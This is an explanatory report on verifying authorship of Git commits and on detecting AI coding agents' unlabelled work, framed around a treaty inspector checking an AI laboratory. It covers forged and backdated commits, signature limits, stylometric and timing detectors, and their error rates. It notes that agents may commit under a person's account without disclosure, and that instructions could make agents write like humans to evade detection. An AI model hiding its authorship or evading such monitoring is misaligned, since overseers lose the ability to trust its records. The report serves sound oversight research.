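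## Can the names, dates and signatures on a commit be trusted?

An unmarked commit still has an author, a committer and two dates. Suppose that an agreement restricting research took effect on 15 March 2027. The eleven-line change has no agent marker, its author is Maya, a researcher in New York, and its dates put it a week before the agreement. The commit contains these fields:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
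|---|---|---|
| Tree | 8f3c1e... | Git computes it from the project's files |
| Parent | c41d97... | The ID of the commit that this one builds on |
| Author | Maya, maya@lab.example | Settings on the user's machine |
| Author date | 8 March 2027, 10:05, UTC−4 | The machine's clock, or a date that the user supplied |
| Committer | Maya, maya@lab.example | Settings on the user's machine |
| Committer date | 8 March 2027, 10:05, UTC−4 | The machine's clock, or a date that the user supplied |
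| Message | "Stabilise updates after run 412" | Whoever made the commit, person or agent |

Only the first two values depend on the content of the project. Git accepts almost anything for the rest. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a forged commit that carries the name and e-mail address of Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel. GitHub's website makes the forgery more convincing, because it matches the e-mail address to Rauch's account and links the commit to his profile. The link only shows whose address is in the commit, and anyone could have put it there.

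The commit's ID depends on all seven fields, so an inspector who wrote down the ID on 18 March can use it to confirm that the date hasn't changed since. But the date could already have been false, because Git computes the ID from whatever date the commit contains.

People do change these fields after committing. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared archived copies of public repositories and found about 1.16 million commits that someone had replaced with a version containing identical files but different details. The author changed in about 667,000 of them, and the author date in about 769,000. Many of these edits were presumably harmless, such as correcting an e-mail address.

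### How signing works

A cryptographic signature is harder to fake than a name. Maya's computer first generates a pair of keys. She keeps the private key and uploads the public key to the server. When she makes a commit, a signing program uses the private key to compute a signature from the fields in the table, and Git stores the signature in the commit. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with her private key from exactly those fields. The fields include the tree and parent IDs, so the signature also covers the files and the earlier history. However, if Maya signs a commit with a false date, the signature is still valid.

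GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that GitHub marks a commit "Verified" when it has successfully checked the signature, usually against a public key in the user's account. The mark does little to confirm the author field, because signing verifies only the committer's identity, according to the help pages of GitLab, another hosting service. Maya could sign a commit that names a colleague as the author. GitHub would downgrade the mark to "Partially verified" only if the colleague had turned on vigilant mode, a stricter setting.

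GitHub also records when it verified each signature, and users can't edit that record. This is good evidence that the commit existed by that time. But the "Verified" mark stays even if Maya later reports her key stolen, because GitHub doesn't check old signatures again.

In public repositories, a missing signature means little. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of the 5.87 billion commits in the World of Code archive. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025), which left out bots and commits made on the website, found that signing increased after GitHub introduced vigilant mode and then declined around 2023–2024. If a laboratory set its server to reject unsigned commits on the main branch, an unsigned commit there would need an explanation.

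A squash merge can turn unsigned commits into a "Verified" one. GitHub creates the combined commit and can't use Maya's private key, so it signs with its own. Mergify's *(Un)signed commits* describes how the company, which makes tools for merging code, reported this to GitHub as a way around the rule requiring signed commits. GitHub replied that this was allowed, and that it did not treat its own signatures as "somehow 'less' verified" than a user's.

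If Maya chooses "rebase and merge" instead, GitHub copies her commits onto the main branch one by one, and the copies have no verified signatures. On a server that a laboratory runs itself, GitHub signs commits made through the website only if an administrator has enabled this. The rules have also changed. In 2021, GitHub still made an exception for some squash merges. An inspector should therefore check which key signed a commit. The server's key shows that the server created the commit, which may help to date it, but it does not show who wrote the code.

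### A valid signature from the wrong hands

Even Maya's own signature doesn't show that she wrote the code or was at her desk. The Strategy Unit's *Verifying Git Commits* (2025), a guide to setting up signatures, has the reader create a key and run four commands, after which Git signs every commit automatically. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents most often commit by running Git from the command line on the developer's behalf, and may not disclose that they did.

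If an agent does this in Maya's session, Git finds her key and signs the commit, which is then indistinguishable from one she typed herself. A passphrase on the key would help only if she had to enter it each time, but many programs remember it for hours. The signature shows that a person or program with access to Maya's key approved the commit.

A bot's signature is more informative. GitHub verifies one only if the request came from the bot's account and did not specify a different author or committer. A verified signature is therefore strong evidence that the bot's account made the commit. A laboratory could get a similar benefit by giving agents their own keys. But a bot's signature doesn't help identify commits that agents make through a person's account.

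### Touch keys, signed pushes and short-lived certificates

Some stronger methods provide evidence of time or of a person's presence:

| Method | Whose identity? | When? | Was a person there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | Whoever can use the key | Only the signer's clock | Unknown |
| Key that needs a touch | Whoever has the device | Only the signer's clock | Somebody touched the device |
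| Signed push | Whoever can use the pusher's key | The server's clock, for the push | Unknown, unless the key needs a touch |
| Short-lived certificate in a public log | Whoever can use the login | The log's clock | Perhaps at login |

With a touch key, the private key stays inside a small device, typically one that plugs into a USB port. When Git requests a signature, the device signs only after somebody touches it. Some of these devices include a flag in the signature that lets an inspector check later whether there was a touch. An agent can't produce the touch with software alone. But a developer could touch the device to approve an agent's commits without reading any of them, and the signatures would be the same as if the developer had written all the code. Some devices also accept one touch for several signatures in quick succession.

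A signed push covers the act of sending commits to the server. The server first issues a one-time value, which can include the current time. Maya's machine signs a statement containing that value, the branch name, and the IDs of the branch's old and new commits. This ties the push to a key and a time. It also records who moved the branch, which a commit signature cannot do. Git doesn't store these statements by default, so the server has to be set up to keep them.

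With short-lived certificates, such as those from the open-source project Sigstore, Maya doesn't need to keep a long-term key. She logs in with her work account, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that links a new key to that account for about ten minutes. She signs the commit, and a public log records the signature and the time. The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly insert an entry with an earlier date. An agent could still sign while her login remained active, and automated jobs can get certificates under their own identities.

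This method is still rare. *Claimed or Attested?* reports that the category that includes Sigstore accounts for 0.02% of signed commits. A private laboratory might also object to a public log, which could reveal its employees' e-mail addresses and how often they commit. The laboratory could run its own log instead, but inspectors would need some assurance that it hadn't rewritten the entries.

### Checking whether the dates are possible

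Most commits an inspector sees have none of these protections, but a false date can still conflict with other evidence. The simplest check is whether a commit is dated earlier than its parent. The inspector can also look for time zones that don't exist or don't fit the place and season, and for mentions of things that hadn't happened yet. For example, Git has supported signatures with SSH keys only since version 2.34, released in November 2021, so an SSH signature on a commit dated 2019 is suspicious. If the server recorded when it received the commit, the inspector can compare that time with the commit's dates.

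Odd dates can also have innocent causes. *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) notes that commit times come from a local clock, which may be wrong. *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014) found some dates as late as the 22nd century and others older than most version-control systems, but these were less than 0.1% of its data. At that rate, a repository with 100,000 commits could contain dozens of such dates without any deception.

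Gaps between the two dates on a commit are much more common. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) explains that in Linux development, where programmers send changes by e-mail, the author date can be the time of the e-mail, while the committer date is when someone applied the change. Rebasing, which moves commits onto a different parent, also separates the dates. It keeps the author date and resets the committer date to the current time, according to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022). An author date earlier than the parent's is therefore often harmless, but a committer date earlier than the parent's is harder to explain.

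Maya's commit fails several of these checks. Both of its dates are 8 March, but its parent's committer date is 17 March. Since the commit contains the parent's ID, nobody could have made it before the parent existed. Its time zone is also odd, because a machine in New York should have recorded UTC−5 on 8 March. The clocks there don't change to UTC−4 until 14 March 2027. The message mentions run 412, which began on 16 March according to the cluster's log. The server received the commit on 18 March.

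There could be an innocent explanation. Maya might have written the change on 8 March, then rebased it onto newer code on the 17th and edited the message to mention the run. Git has an option that copies the author date to the committer date during a rebase, which would explain why both are early. But the rebase would also have kept the original time zone, UTC−5. A slow clock wouldn't explain the time zone either, since a New York machine with its clock set to 8 March would also have used UTC−5. If Maya was visiting Halifax, which is at UTC−4 in early March, the time zone would be correct. The inspector could look at her other commits from that week and ask where she was.

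Even without an explanation, the inspector can estimate when the commit was made without relying on its own dates. It can't be older than its parent, and the server had it by 18 March. If the parent's date is right, somebody made the commit on 17 or 18 March, after the agreement took effect. The eleven lines could still be older, because Maya might have written them in an earlier commit that the rebase replaced. Her reflog or the agent's session log might show whether she did.

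### Two forgeries and how people noticed them

In March 2021, somebody added two malicious commits to the code of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reports that the commits were made under the names of Rasmus Lerdorf, who founded the project, and Nikita Popov, one of its maintainers. Both commits had the message "Fix typo" but contained a backdoor. In BleepingComputer's *PHP's Git server hacked to add backdoors to PHP source code*, Popov says routine code review caught the first commit within a couple of hours, and the changes were "rather obviously malicious".

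The false name briefly misled the maintainers. Nikita Popov responded to the first commit by revoking Lerdorf's access, then realised that any account with permission to push could have used Lerdorf's name. Popov (2021) announced that everything pointed to a compromised server. The access logs later showed that somebody had logged in to both men's accounts with passwords. Several developers suggested requiring signed commits, which would have stopped an attacker who had only a stolen password. Lerdorf agreed that the project could require them for PHP's main code.

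The attackers who compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, copied their false commit details from real commits. According to Burckhardt's *Trivy Under Attack Again* (2026), they used a stolen credential to redirect 75 of the 76 version tags in a related tool to new, malicious commits. (Microsoft's *Detecting investigating defending against Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) counts 76 of 77.) Version tags are names such as "0.33.0" that point to particular commits. For each tag, the attackers copied the author, committer, both dates and message from the commit it had previously pointed to.

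The copies still had detectable flaws. GitHub had signed the original commits, and the attackers couldn't reproduce its signature. Some of the new commits were dated 2021 or 2022 but had a parent from March 2026. Each also changed only one file, while the originals had typically changed several. An automated scanner at Socket, the security company that published Burckhardt's analysis, had flagged the code as malicious. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* recommends checking that a commit's date is consistent with those of its tag and release, and that the commit history looks plausible. The copied dates could have passed the first check, but the history would have failed the second because of the parent from March 2026.

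The forged Rauch commit came from the same attack. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) describes it and another commit that impersonated a real Trivy maintainer. Both were unsigned and backdated. BoostSecurity dated the attack from the record of an automated job that started when the attackers pushed a release tag at 17:43:37 UTC on 19 March. It argues that requiring signatures would have blocked the attack, but that might not have worked for long, because the malicious build had access to Aqua Security's signing key and its passphrase.

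In both cases, the code was malicious, so reviewers and scanners had something to find. An agent's change under Maya's name would probably be ordinary, working code. It would have her real e-mail address, accurate dates and perhaps a valid signature, so none of the checks that exposed the Trivy commits would flag it.

### Commits as evidence in the Bankman-Fried trial

Commit history has also served as evidence in a criminal trial. Prosecutors in New York used it in October 2023 at the trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was accused of defrauding its customers. *The FTX jury suffers through a code review* (Lopatto, 2023) describes a commit they showed the jury, dated 31 July 2019 and with the name of Nishad Singh, an FTX engineer. It added a setting called "allow_negative", which let an account's balance fall below zero. A second piece of code from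 the same day, with Singh's username, turned the setting on for Alameda Research, a trading firm also majority-owned by Bankman-Fried.

Bankman-Fried didn't write code, and his name wasn't on the change. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, linked him to it. Wang testified that he had supervised the work and, Courthouse News reports, that Bankman-Fried had ordered the feature. Prosecutors also had a tweet from the same day, in which Bankman-Fried said Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's" (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried wanted to shut down trading firm Alameda weeks before FTX*). The tweet was a record outside FTX's control, while the commit came from FTX's own code database and was supported by Wang's testimony.

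The commit showed what the code did but not why anyone wanted it. In Axios' *FTX co-founder Gary Wang says SBF steered privileges given to Alameda* (2023), a defence lawyer suggests that the setting was part of Alameda's role as a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell so that other customers can trade. Molly White, who covered the trial in a newsletter, reports that Singh and Wang both testified that its original purpose was legitimate. The case against Bankman-Fried depended heavily on Alameda's later use of the setting to withdraw customers' money. The jury convicted him in November 2023.

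There were also reasons to doubt the witnesses. Wang had pleaded guilty and hoped that cooperating would keep him out of prison. Singh, who is named on the commit, admitted that he had backdated transactions at Bankman-Fried's request to inflate FTX's revenue, according to White. Since he had falsified dates in other company records, there is good reason not to rely on a commit's date alone.

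## Can writing style reveal an agent once the labels are gone?

Maya's commit carries her real name and perhaps a valid signature. An inspector who has only the repository must therefore examine the eleven lines of code and the prose around them, such as the commit message and any surviving pull request description.

Researchers used stylometry, which infers an author from habits of style, to identify human programmers well before coding agents existed. An early example is *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, which Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues presented in 2015. The main clues to a human author are habits in the code, such as indenting with tabs or spaces, or calling a counter "idx" or "i". Ghaleb (2026) found in *AgenTag* that agents write fairly similar code but describe it in distinctive ways, so the main clues to which agent wrote a change are in its description.

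### Judging the code by itself

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier on labelled examples to detect AI-written Python functions. Most of their human examples came from 2018, before language models could write useful code. For each human function, they had one model describe it in English and another write a new function from the description. Both functions in a pair did the same job, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by learning which jobs people give to AI. On new functions, its AUC was 0.964, where 0.5 would be guessing.

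Other detectors use token probabilities and need no labelled examples. They run the code through a language model, which assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and check how often the author picked a likely one. AI-written text tends to contain more of these predictable choices than human text does. But code offers fewer choices than prose. After "for i in", a great many Python programmers will type "range", and so will an agent. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) gives this as a reason why code is harder to classify than ordinary writing.

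Detectors that work well on familiar code can fail on unfamiliar code. Orel and colleagues' AICD Bench, whose four categories of code came up earlier, has about 2 million samples from people and 77 models. For its main test, the researchers trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tried them on other languages and kinds of software.

They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. It equals twice their product divided by their sum, so a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% give an F1 of 0.67. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for AI code and the F1 for human code. The averages over all detectors were:

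| Kind of software | Programming language | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen in training | 0.63 |
| Seen in training | New | 0.42 |
| New | Seen in training | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.21 |

The detectors' performance fell much more on unfamiliar kinds of software than on unfamiliar programming languages. The unfamiliar kinds were general-purpose programs and research code, and an inspector at an AI laboratory would be reading research code. Over the whole test, none of the detectors that Orel and colleagues trained beat random guessing, which scored 0.46.

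A detector can do worse than guessing if it gives nearly every sample the same label. Six of the trained detectors each scored 0.18, which is what a program would get on this test by always choosing the rarer label. Orel and colleagues found that every sample misjudged by all the detectors was human code labelled as AI. The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, which scored 0.62 on a 5% sample. It had no special training but was instructed to reason before answering.

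In a separate test, detectors had to sort code into the four categories. The best one labelled 58% of hybrid samples as fully AI-written and only 39% as hybrid. Most of these errors involved human programs that a model had rewritten. An inspector might not mind that mistake, since a model did produce the final text. The detector also recognised only 77% of the purely human code, which is more worrying.

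Djire tested two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, and found that they labelled almost everything as AI-written. Each comparison had equal numbers of human and AI programs, so both detectors had 50% accuracy, which looks like random guessing. But their F1 for human code was zero because they hardly ever identified it.

Djire concludes that code detectors have a "half-life" and become obsolete as new models replace the ones that researchers tested them on. This experiment is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. It used 18 human programs and 126 AI programs from tools of around 2023, such as Code Llama and an early ChatGPT. Those tools are about as old as the detectors, so ageing can't easily explain why the detectors failed. They may instead transfer badly to short programming exercises.

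General-purpose models did better in some of Djire's tests, but their performance depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, had an F1 for human code of at least 0.75 against every generator when Djire asked only who had written the program. When Djire told it to consider the program's vocabulary and purpose first, its F1 fell to 0.40 or less. An inspector using such a model would have to test the exact instructions on code of known origin, preferably from the same laboratory.

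### Telling one agent from another

Commit messages and pull requests provide more clues to which agent wrote them. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained a classifier to tell which of five agents had produced a pull request. The classifier used 41 measurements, including the length of the description, the number of bullet points and how evenly the changes were spread across files. Its F1 score, weighted by the number of pull requests from each agent, was 97.2%.

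That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier can tell agents from people, because the data contained no human pull requests. Codex also raised the figure considerably, because it accounted for 65% of the data and was easy to recognise. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and mistook many of the others for Devin's.

The fingerprinting study also shows how easy it is to misread a detector. It found that multi-line commit messages were the best clue to Codex and concluded that Codex writes unusually detailed messages. In AgenTag, which uses the same pull requests, Ghaleb found that Codex's messages are in fact unusually short. The measure helped identify Codex because Codex scored low on it, but the earlier analysis showed only how useful each measure was, not whether high or low scores indicated a given agent.

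Agent markers can cause a similar confusion, because a "Co-authored-by" trailer makes a one-line commit message look like a multi-line one. Before Ghaleb removed the markers, 84% of Devin's commit messages looked multi-line, compared with 28% afterwards. A detector that seems to recognise Devin's writing style might therefore be responding to its markers.

Several habits remain after the markers are gone. In 97% of Copilot's pull requests, the first commit has the message "Initial plan". Claude Code typically writes a summary line followed by a bulleted list, and its median message is 231 characters, compared with 35 for Codex. These habits are by-products of how the agents work, unlike a watermark, which a developer would add deliberately.

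### Agent or person?

AgenTag also tackles the question that matters more to an inspector, whether a pull request came from an agent or a person. Ghaleb removed trailers, links to tools, standard templates and the agents' names, then tested detectors on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests:

| What the detector could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| Code only | 0.65 |
| Pull request title and description | 0.85 |
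| Title, description and commit messages | 0.88 |
| All of these, plus measurements such as the number of files changed | 0.89 |

Adding code to the titles and descriptions made little difference. The human pull requests came from more popular projects, which could explain some of the apparent success. Ghaleb therefore ran a stricter test on 810 projects that contained both human and agent pull requests, using separate projects for training and testing. A detector using only titles and descriptions still had an F1 of 0.81.

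Horikawa and colleagues tried the harder task of judging single commits. They collected 7.8 million commits from the 1,226 established projects mentioned earlier and masked the agents' markers. They trained detectors on some projects and tested them on others, keeping agent commits at their real proportion of 5.9%.

Their best detector used the words in the commit message and the changed code, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Its AUC was 0.859, but its precision was only 0.332, so about two thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Some of those labels may be wrong, like those on the pull requests discussed earlier. Looking only at the most suspicious commits didn't help much. Another of their detectors had a precision of 0.316 for the 1% of commits it scored highest, and those included only about 5% of the agents' commits.

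Newer and larger models didn't remove the difficulty. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples. A conventional classifier using 32 simple measurements had an AUC of 0.783, a difference within the margin of error. The best detector on this sample used a small language model for code and was trained on 100,000 commits. It had an AUC of 0.852 when it read only commit messages, but 0.589 when it read only the changed code.

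### Mostly a matter of length

Commit messages help reveal agents largely because agents write longer ones. In a typical project that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, and the median human one had 10. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed had an AUC of 0.789, compared with 0.792 for the conventional classifier, which used all 32 measurements.

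Each agent commit was paired with a human one from the same project, month and programming language, with a message and a change of roughly similar size, to see what differences remained apart from size. On these pairs, the conventional classifier's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and the word-based detector's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot was easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.692 and 0.737 on matched pairs.

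Maya's commit gives the inspector little text to examine. Its message, "Stabilise updates after run 412", has five words, and the change has eleven lines. A detector that relies on length would probably score it as human whoever wrote it. If a squash merge combined several agent commits and Maya typed the final message herself, the main branch would lack the longer messages that could have revealed the agent.

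Commit messages are also easy to change. A laboratory that limits its agents to one-line messages, perhaps only because its staff find long ones annoying, would remove much of the evidence these detectors use. Ghaleb notes that a project's instruction file could tell an agent to write in a plainer, more human style.

### New agents and changing habits

AI laboratories often use agents before releasing them, so an inspector may need to detect an agent that was not in the detector's training data. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by leaving out one agent at a time, along with every project in which it appeared. For Claude Code, the AUC of the detector that used words fell to 0.524. The conventional classifier had a higher AUC, 0.702, but its cut-off for flagging commits, set using the other agents' commits, was so far off that it caught only about one in 200 of Claude Code's.

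Among the agents left out of training, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules were much easier to recognise, with AUCs of about 0.9, though the tests included few of their commits. The detectors in these tests had trained on many Claude Code commits, so they may have learned only that agents write long messages.

An inspector could ask the laboratory for examples from its own agents. In AgenTag, Ghaleb added a new agent to a detector using only ten labelled pull requests. The macro F1 over all five agents was 0.674, which might help an inspector decide what to examine first but would be poor evidence in a dispute. The test measured only how well the detector identified which agent had made a pull request, so it doesn't show that ten examples would be enough to tell the new agent from people.

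Even a familiar agent can become harder to recognise. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and applied it to each later month without updating it. The detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. They suggest that changes in Copilot's message templates may explain this. An "Initial plan" line appeared in 26.3% of its messages in February 2026 but in only 8.8% two months later, before becoming more common again.

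Retraining on newer commits improved detection of Claude Code. On commits from August 2026, the word-based detector had an AUC of 0.631 when trained on data through June 2025 and 0.801 when trained on data through July 2026. But retraining requires recent commits with reliable labels. Researchers get these from projects where agents still identify themselves, and an inspector may not have any from a laboratory that has stopped labelling its agents' work.

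### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Ghaleb concludes that agents' work can be reliably attributed. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help reviewers decide what to look at but "cannot replace recorded attribution". The contrast is surprising because both started from the AIDev dataset.

Part of the explanation is that AgenTag analyzed pull requests, which have a title, a description and often several commit messages, and so contain more prose than a single commit. Horikawa and colleagues judged one commit at a time on a project's main branch, where squash merges may already have removed some of that material. They also removed "Initial plan" lines from the input to their word-based detector because they considered these a leftover label, whereas Ghaleb treats the same phrase as a genuine habit.

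The mix of agents matters too. Codex wrote most of AgenTag's agent pull requests, and Claude Code, the hardest of the five agents to identify, wrote 1.4%. The other study did not include Codex, and most of its agent commits came from Claude Code.

The results are closer when the tasks are more alike. Horikawa and colleagues compared their detectors with AgenTag on balanced data, using only commit messages. They scored both with weighted F1, which gives larger groups more weight. AgenTag scored 0.769, and their best detector scored 0.780.

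Their data also show that the choice of score can make a detector look much better than it is. On the full set of commits, the word-based detector had a weighted F1 of 0.919, although two thirds of its flags were wrong. Agents made only 5.9% of these commits, so the score mostly reflects how well the detector handles human work. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 0.912.

The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Style provides evidence of whether an agent was involved, especially when a whole pull request survives. But that evidence is too weak to establish who made a particular commit, which a treaty inspector would often need to know.

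### What the error rates would mean at a laboratory

Precision depends on the share of commits that agents make, so the detector that scored 0.332 would have a very different precision at an AI laboratory where agents make most of the commits.

The detector wrongly flags about 6.3% of human commits, a false-positive rate calculated from the published figures. Out of 1,000 commits, agents made 59 and people made 941. The detector's recall is 0.497, so it catches about 29 of the agents' commits. Those 29 are 33.2% of everything it flags, so it flags about 88 commits in total. The other 59 are human commits, about 6.3% of the 941 that people made.

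Suppose that both error rates stay the same while the agent share changes. For every 1,000 commits, the results would be:

| Agent share | Commits flagged | Flagged commits that are agents' | Commits not flagged | Unflagged commits that are agents' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 88 | 33% | 912 | 3% |
| 50% | 280 | 89% | 720 | 35% |
| 80% | 410 | 97% | 590 | 68% |
| 90% | 454 | 99% | 546 | 83% |

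In the last row, almost every flag is correct, though random flags would also be right 90% of the time. Of the 546 commits the detector didn't flag, agents made 453 and people made 94 (the counts don't add up exactly because of rounding), so the absence of a flag would be very poor evidence that a person did the work.

At such a laboratory, it is easy to find some agent commits but hard to confirm that a commit is human. Under a ban on automated research, an inspector would need to confirm human authorship if the laboratory said that people had written all the changes to its learning algorithms.

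A more sensitive detector would help only a little. The one with the AUC of 0.852 catches 81% of agthe agents' commits, but its published precision implies that it also flags about 25% of human commits. If agents made 90% of all commits, they would still have made about 70% of the ones it left unflagged.

At that agent share, a detector with a false-positive rate of 6.3% would need to catch about 99.5% of agent commits for 95% of the unflagged commits to be human. The best detector on the full set of commits catches 49.7%.

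The assumption of constant error rates is unlikely to hold exactly. A private laboratory might use unfamiliar agents or keep all its commit messages short, and either would lower the recall. But a detector trained on reliable examples from that laboratory might do better than one trained on public projects. The table shows only the effect of changing the agent share, and is not a forecast for any particular company.

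### Estimating the share without judging each commit

A detector that is too unreliable to judge single commits can still help estimate how much of the code agents write, because the inspector only needs to know how often its flags are wrong, not which ones.

Suppose that the detector flags a fraction *f* of all commits, catches a fraction *r* of the agents' commits and wrongly flags a fraction *q* of people's. If the agent share is *s*, then *f* = *sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*. Rearranging this gives:

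*s* = (*f* − *q*) / (*r* − *q*)

With the rates above, *r* is 0.497 and *q* is 0.063. If the detector flagged 41% of a laboratory's commits, the estimated agent share would be 0.347 divided by 0.434, or 80%.

Checking more commits reduces the random error in this estimate, but it can't correct a wrong value for *r* or *q*. If the detector really caught 60% of the laboratory's agent commits, the same 41% would imply an agent share of only 65%. An inspector would therefore want to measure both rates on a sample of the laboratory's own commits, using session logs or other records to show who made each one.

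Daniotti and colleagues made population estimates of this kind with their classifier for Python functions. They applied it to 31 million functions from public GitHub projects, covering all the US developers they could identify and samples of developers in five other countries. By December 2024, they estimated, AI wrote the following shares of the functions:

| Country | AI-written share |
|---|---|
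| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The trend over time supports the method. The US estimate was about 0% in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would be odd if the classifier were detecting something unrelated to AI.

The comparison between countries is less certain because it depends on the classifier making similar errors everywhere. If programmers in China used models whose code the classifier detected less often, China's estimated share would be too low. Daniotti and colleagues also note that many Chinese programmers use a different hosting service, Gitee, so those on GitHub may not be typical. In addition, the AUC of 0.964 was measured on examples produced in the same way as the training data, and results from AICD Bench suggest that such scores can fall sharply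 on other kinds of code.

### Counting favourite words

Simple word counts can also reveal a change in a large population. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the English of coding agents, as dense prose full of technical expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". Engineers already used these terms, but agents use them far more often and in unusual combinations.

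Gruber (2026) quotes results from a project by Louis Abraham that sorted GitHub pull request descriptions into eight groups by vocabulary alone. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by mid-2026. Gruber presents this as evidence of how repetitive Claude's wording is.

Abraham grouped the descriptions by their words, not their authors, so the 45% isn't an agent share. A person might write all the code and ask an agent only for the description, or the reverse. But people's writing habits rarely change so much in 18 months, so a large increase in AI-written descriptions is by far the most plausible explanation.

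After noticing the word "spine" in several AI-generated specifications, Wayne (2026), in *The LLMs yearn for the spines*, counted the public GitHub pull requests with that word in the title. There were more than 17,000 in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025, while the total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of only about 1.5. Wayne couldn't tell which model was responsible, because the count was already rising quickly before the most likely candidates were released. A single very active project could also distort the count. Some of the titles may refer to actual spines, so the word can't show whether an agent wrote any particular pull request.

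People's writing is changing as well. Horikawa and colleagues found that the median commit message labelled human had 7 words in 2020–21, 8 in 2023–24 and 9 in 2025–26. These commits also changed more lines per file in 2025–26 than in the earlier periods. Agents that left no marker may have made some of them, and some people may have used AI to draft their messages or picked up its habits from reading AI-written messages.

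The choice of human examples affects the results. When Horikawa and colleagues trained the conventional classifier against human commits from 2023–24, its AUC was 0.841, compared with 0.792 against recent ones. If human messages keep getting longer, a detector that relies on length will wrongly flag more of them. An inspector who kept using the old false-positive rate would then see the estimated agent share rise, even if the laboratory's agents were doing no more work.

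## Do timing and volume of commits reveal agents?

Maya's eleven-line change is a single commit, so it can't show a pattern of timing. But her account may have thousands of commits, and an inspector can ask whether one person could have made them all. People need sleep and can only type so fast, while agents can work all night and in parallel.

One useful measure is how widely an account's commits spread over the day. If *p*ₕ is the fraction of commits in hour *h*, from 0 to 23, the entropy of the hourly distribution is:

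*H* = −Σ *p*ₕ log₂ *p*ₕ

*H* is 0 bits if every commit falls in the same hour of the day, 3 bits if the commits fall evenly across eight hours, and 4.58 bits if they fall evenly across all 24. Another measure is the number of lines changed per hour:

*L* = (lines added + lines deleted) / active hours

Active hours here are the time between each day's first and last commits, added up over the period. An inspector can also look at the gaps between commits, the number of branches active in the same hour, and the delay between a task being assigned and its first commit. Measuring the delay requires records from outside Git, such as a task tracker. The branch count can be hard to recover later, because a commit doesn't record which branch it was made on.

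Here is an example with invented data for two accounts over ten working days:

| Measure (invented data) | Account A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 440 | 80 |
| Hours of the day with commits | 22 | 8 |
| Entropy, if spread evenly over those hours | 4.46 bits | 3 bits |
| Longest daily break | Just over 2 hours | About 16 hours |
| Median gap between commits on the same day | 11 minutes | 40 minutes |
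| Branches active in the same hour | 6 | 1 |
| Lines changed per active hour | 300 | 50 |
| Delay from assignment to first commit | 6 minutes | 3 hours |

If the dates are right, Account A is almost certainly not one person working unaided. The daily break is the strongest evidence, because entropy calculated over many days can mislead. Someone who works eight hours a day but starts two hours later each day would cover every hour of the day in 12 days and reach the maximum entropy, despite taking 16 hours off daily. Entropy is also unreliable for small samples, since ten commits can't give more than 3.32 bits even if an agent made them around the clock.

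### Other reasons for a 22-hour day

Account A could still have an innocent explanation:

| Explanation | Likely pattern | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated builds | Commits at fixed times, often to the same few files | The job schedule and job logs |
| Shared account | Several people's working days, one after another | Login records, or a separate key for each person |
| Travel | The daily break moves but doesn't disappear | Travel dates and time zone settings |
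| Batch pushes | Many commits reach the server within seconds | A single push record, with commit dates spread over a longer period |

Travel wouldn't explain Account A's two-hour breaks, and the account's commits arrive too steadily through the night to be batch pushes. A shared account would be harder to rule out, because engineers in London, San Francisco and Singapore could easily cover 22 hours and six branches between them.

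Commit timing can also make an agent look human. An agent that works only when its user gives it instructions will stop when the user goes to bed, so its commits could have the same daily break as Engineer B's.

### Bots were more predictable

Researchers were looking for automated commits before coding agents became common. Khosravani and Mockus cite a 2020 study by Dey and colleagues, which found that bots tended to commit in bursts, use formulaic messages and change a limited range of files. Those bots did routine jobs, such as updating the packages a project depends on. Coding agents do more varied work, often under a person's name, so a detector built for the older bots may miss them.

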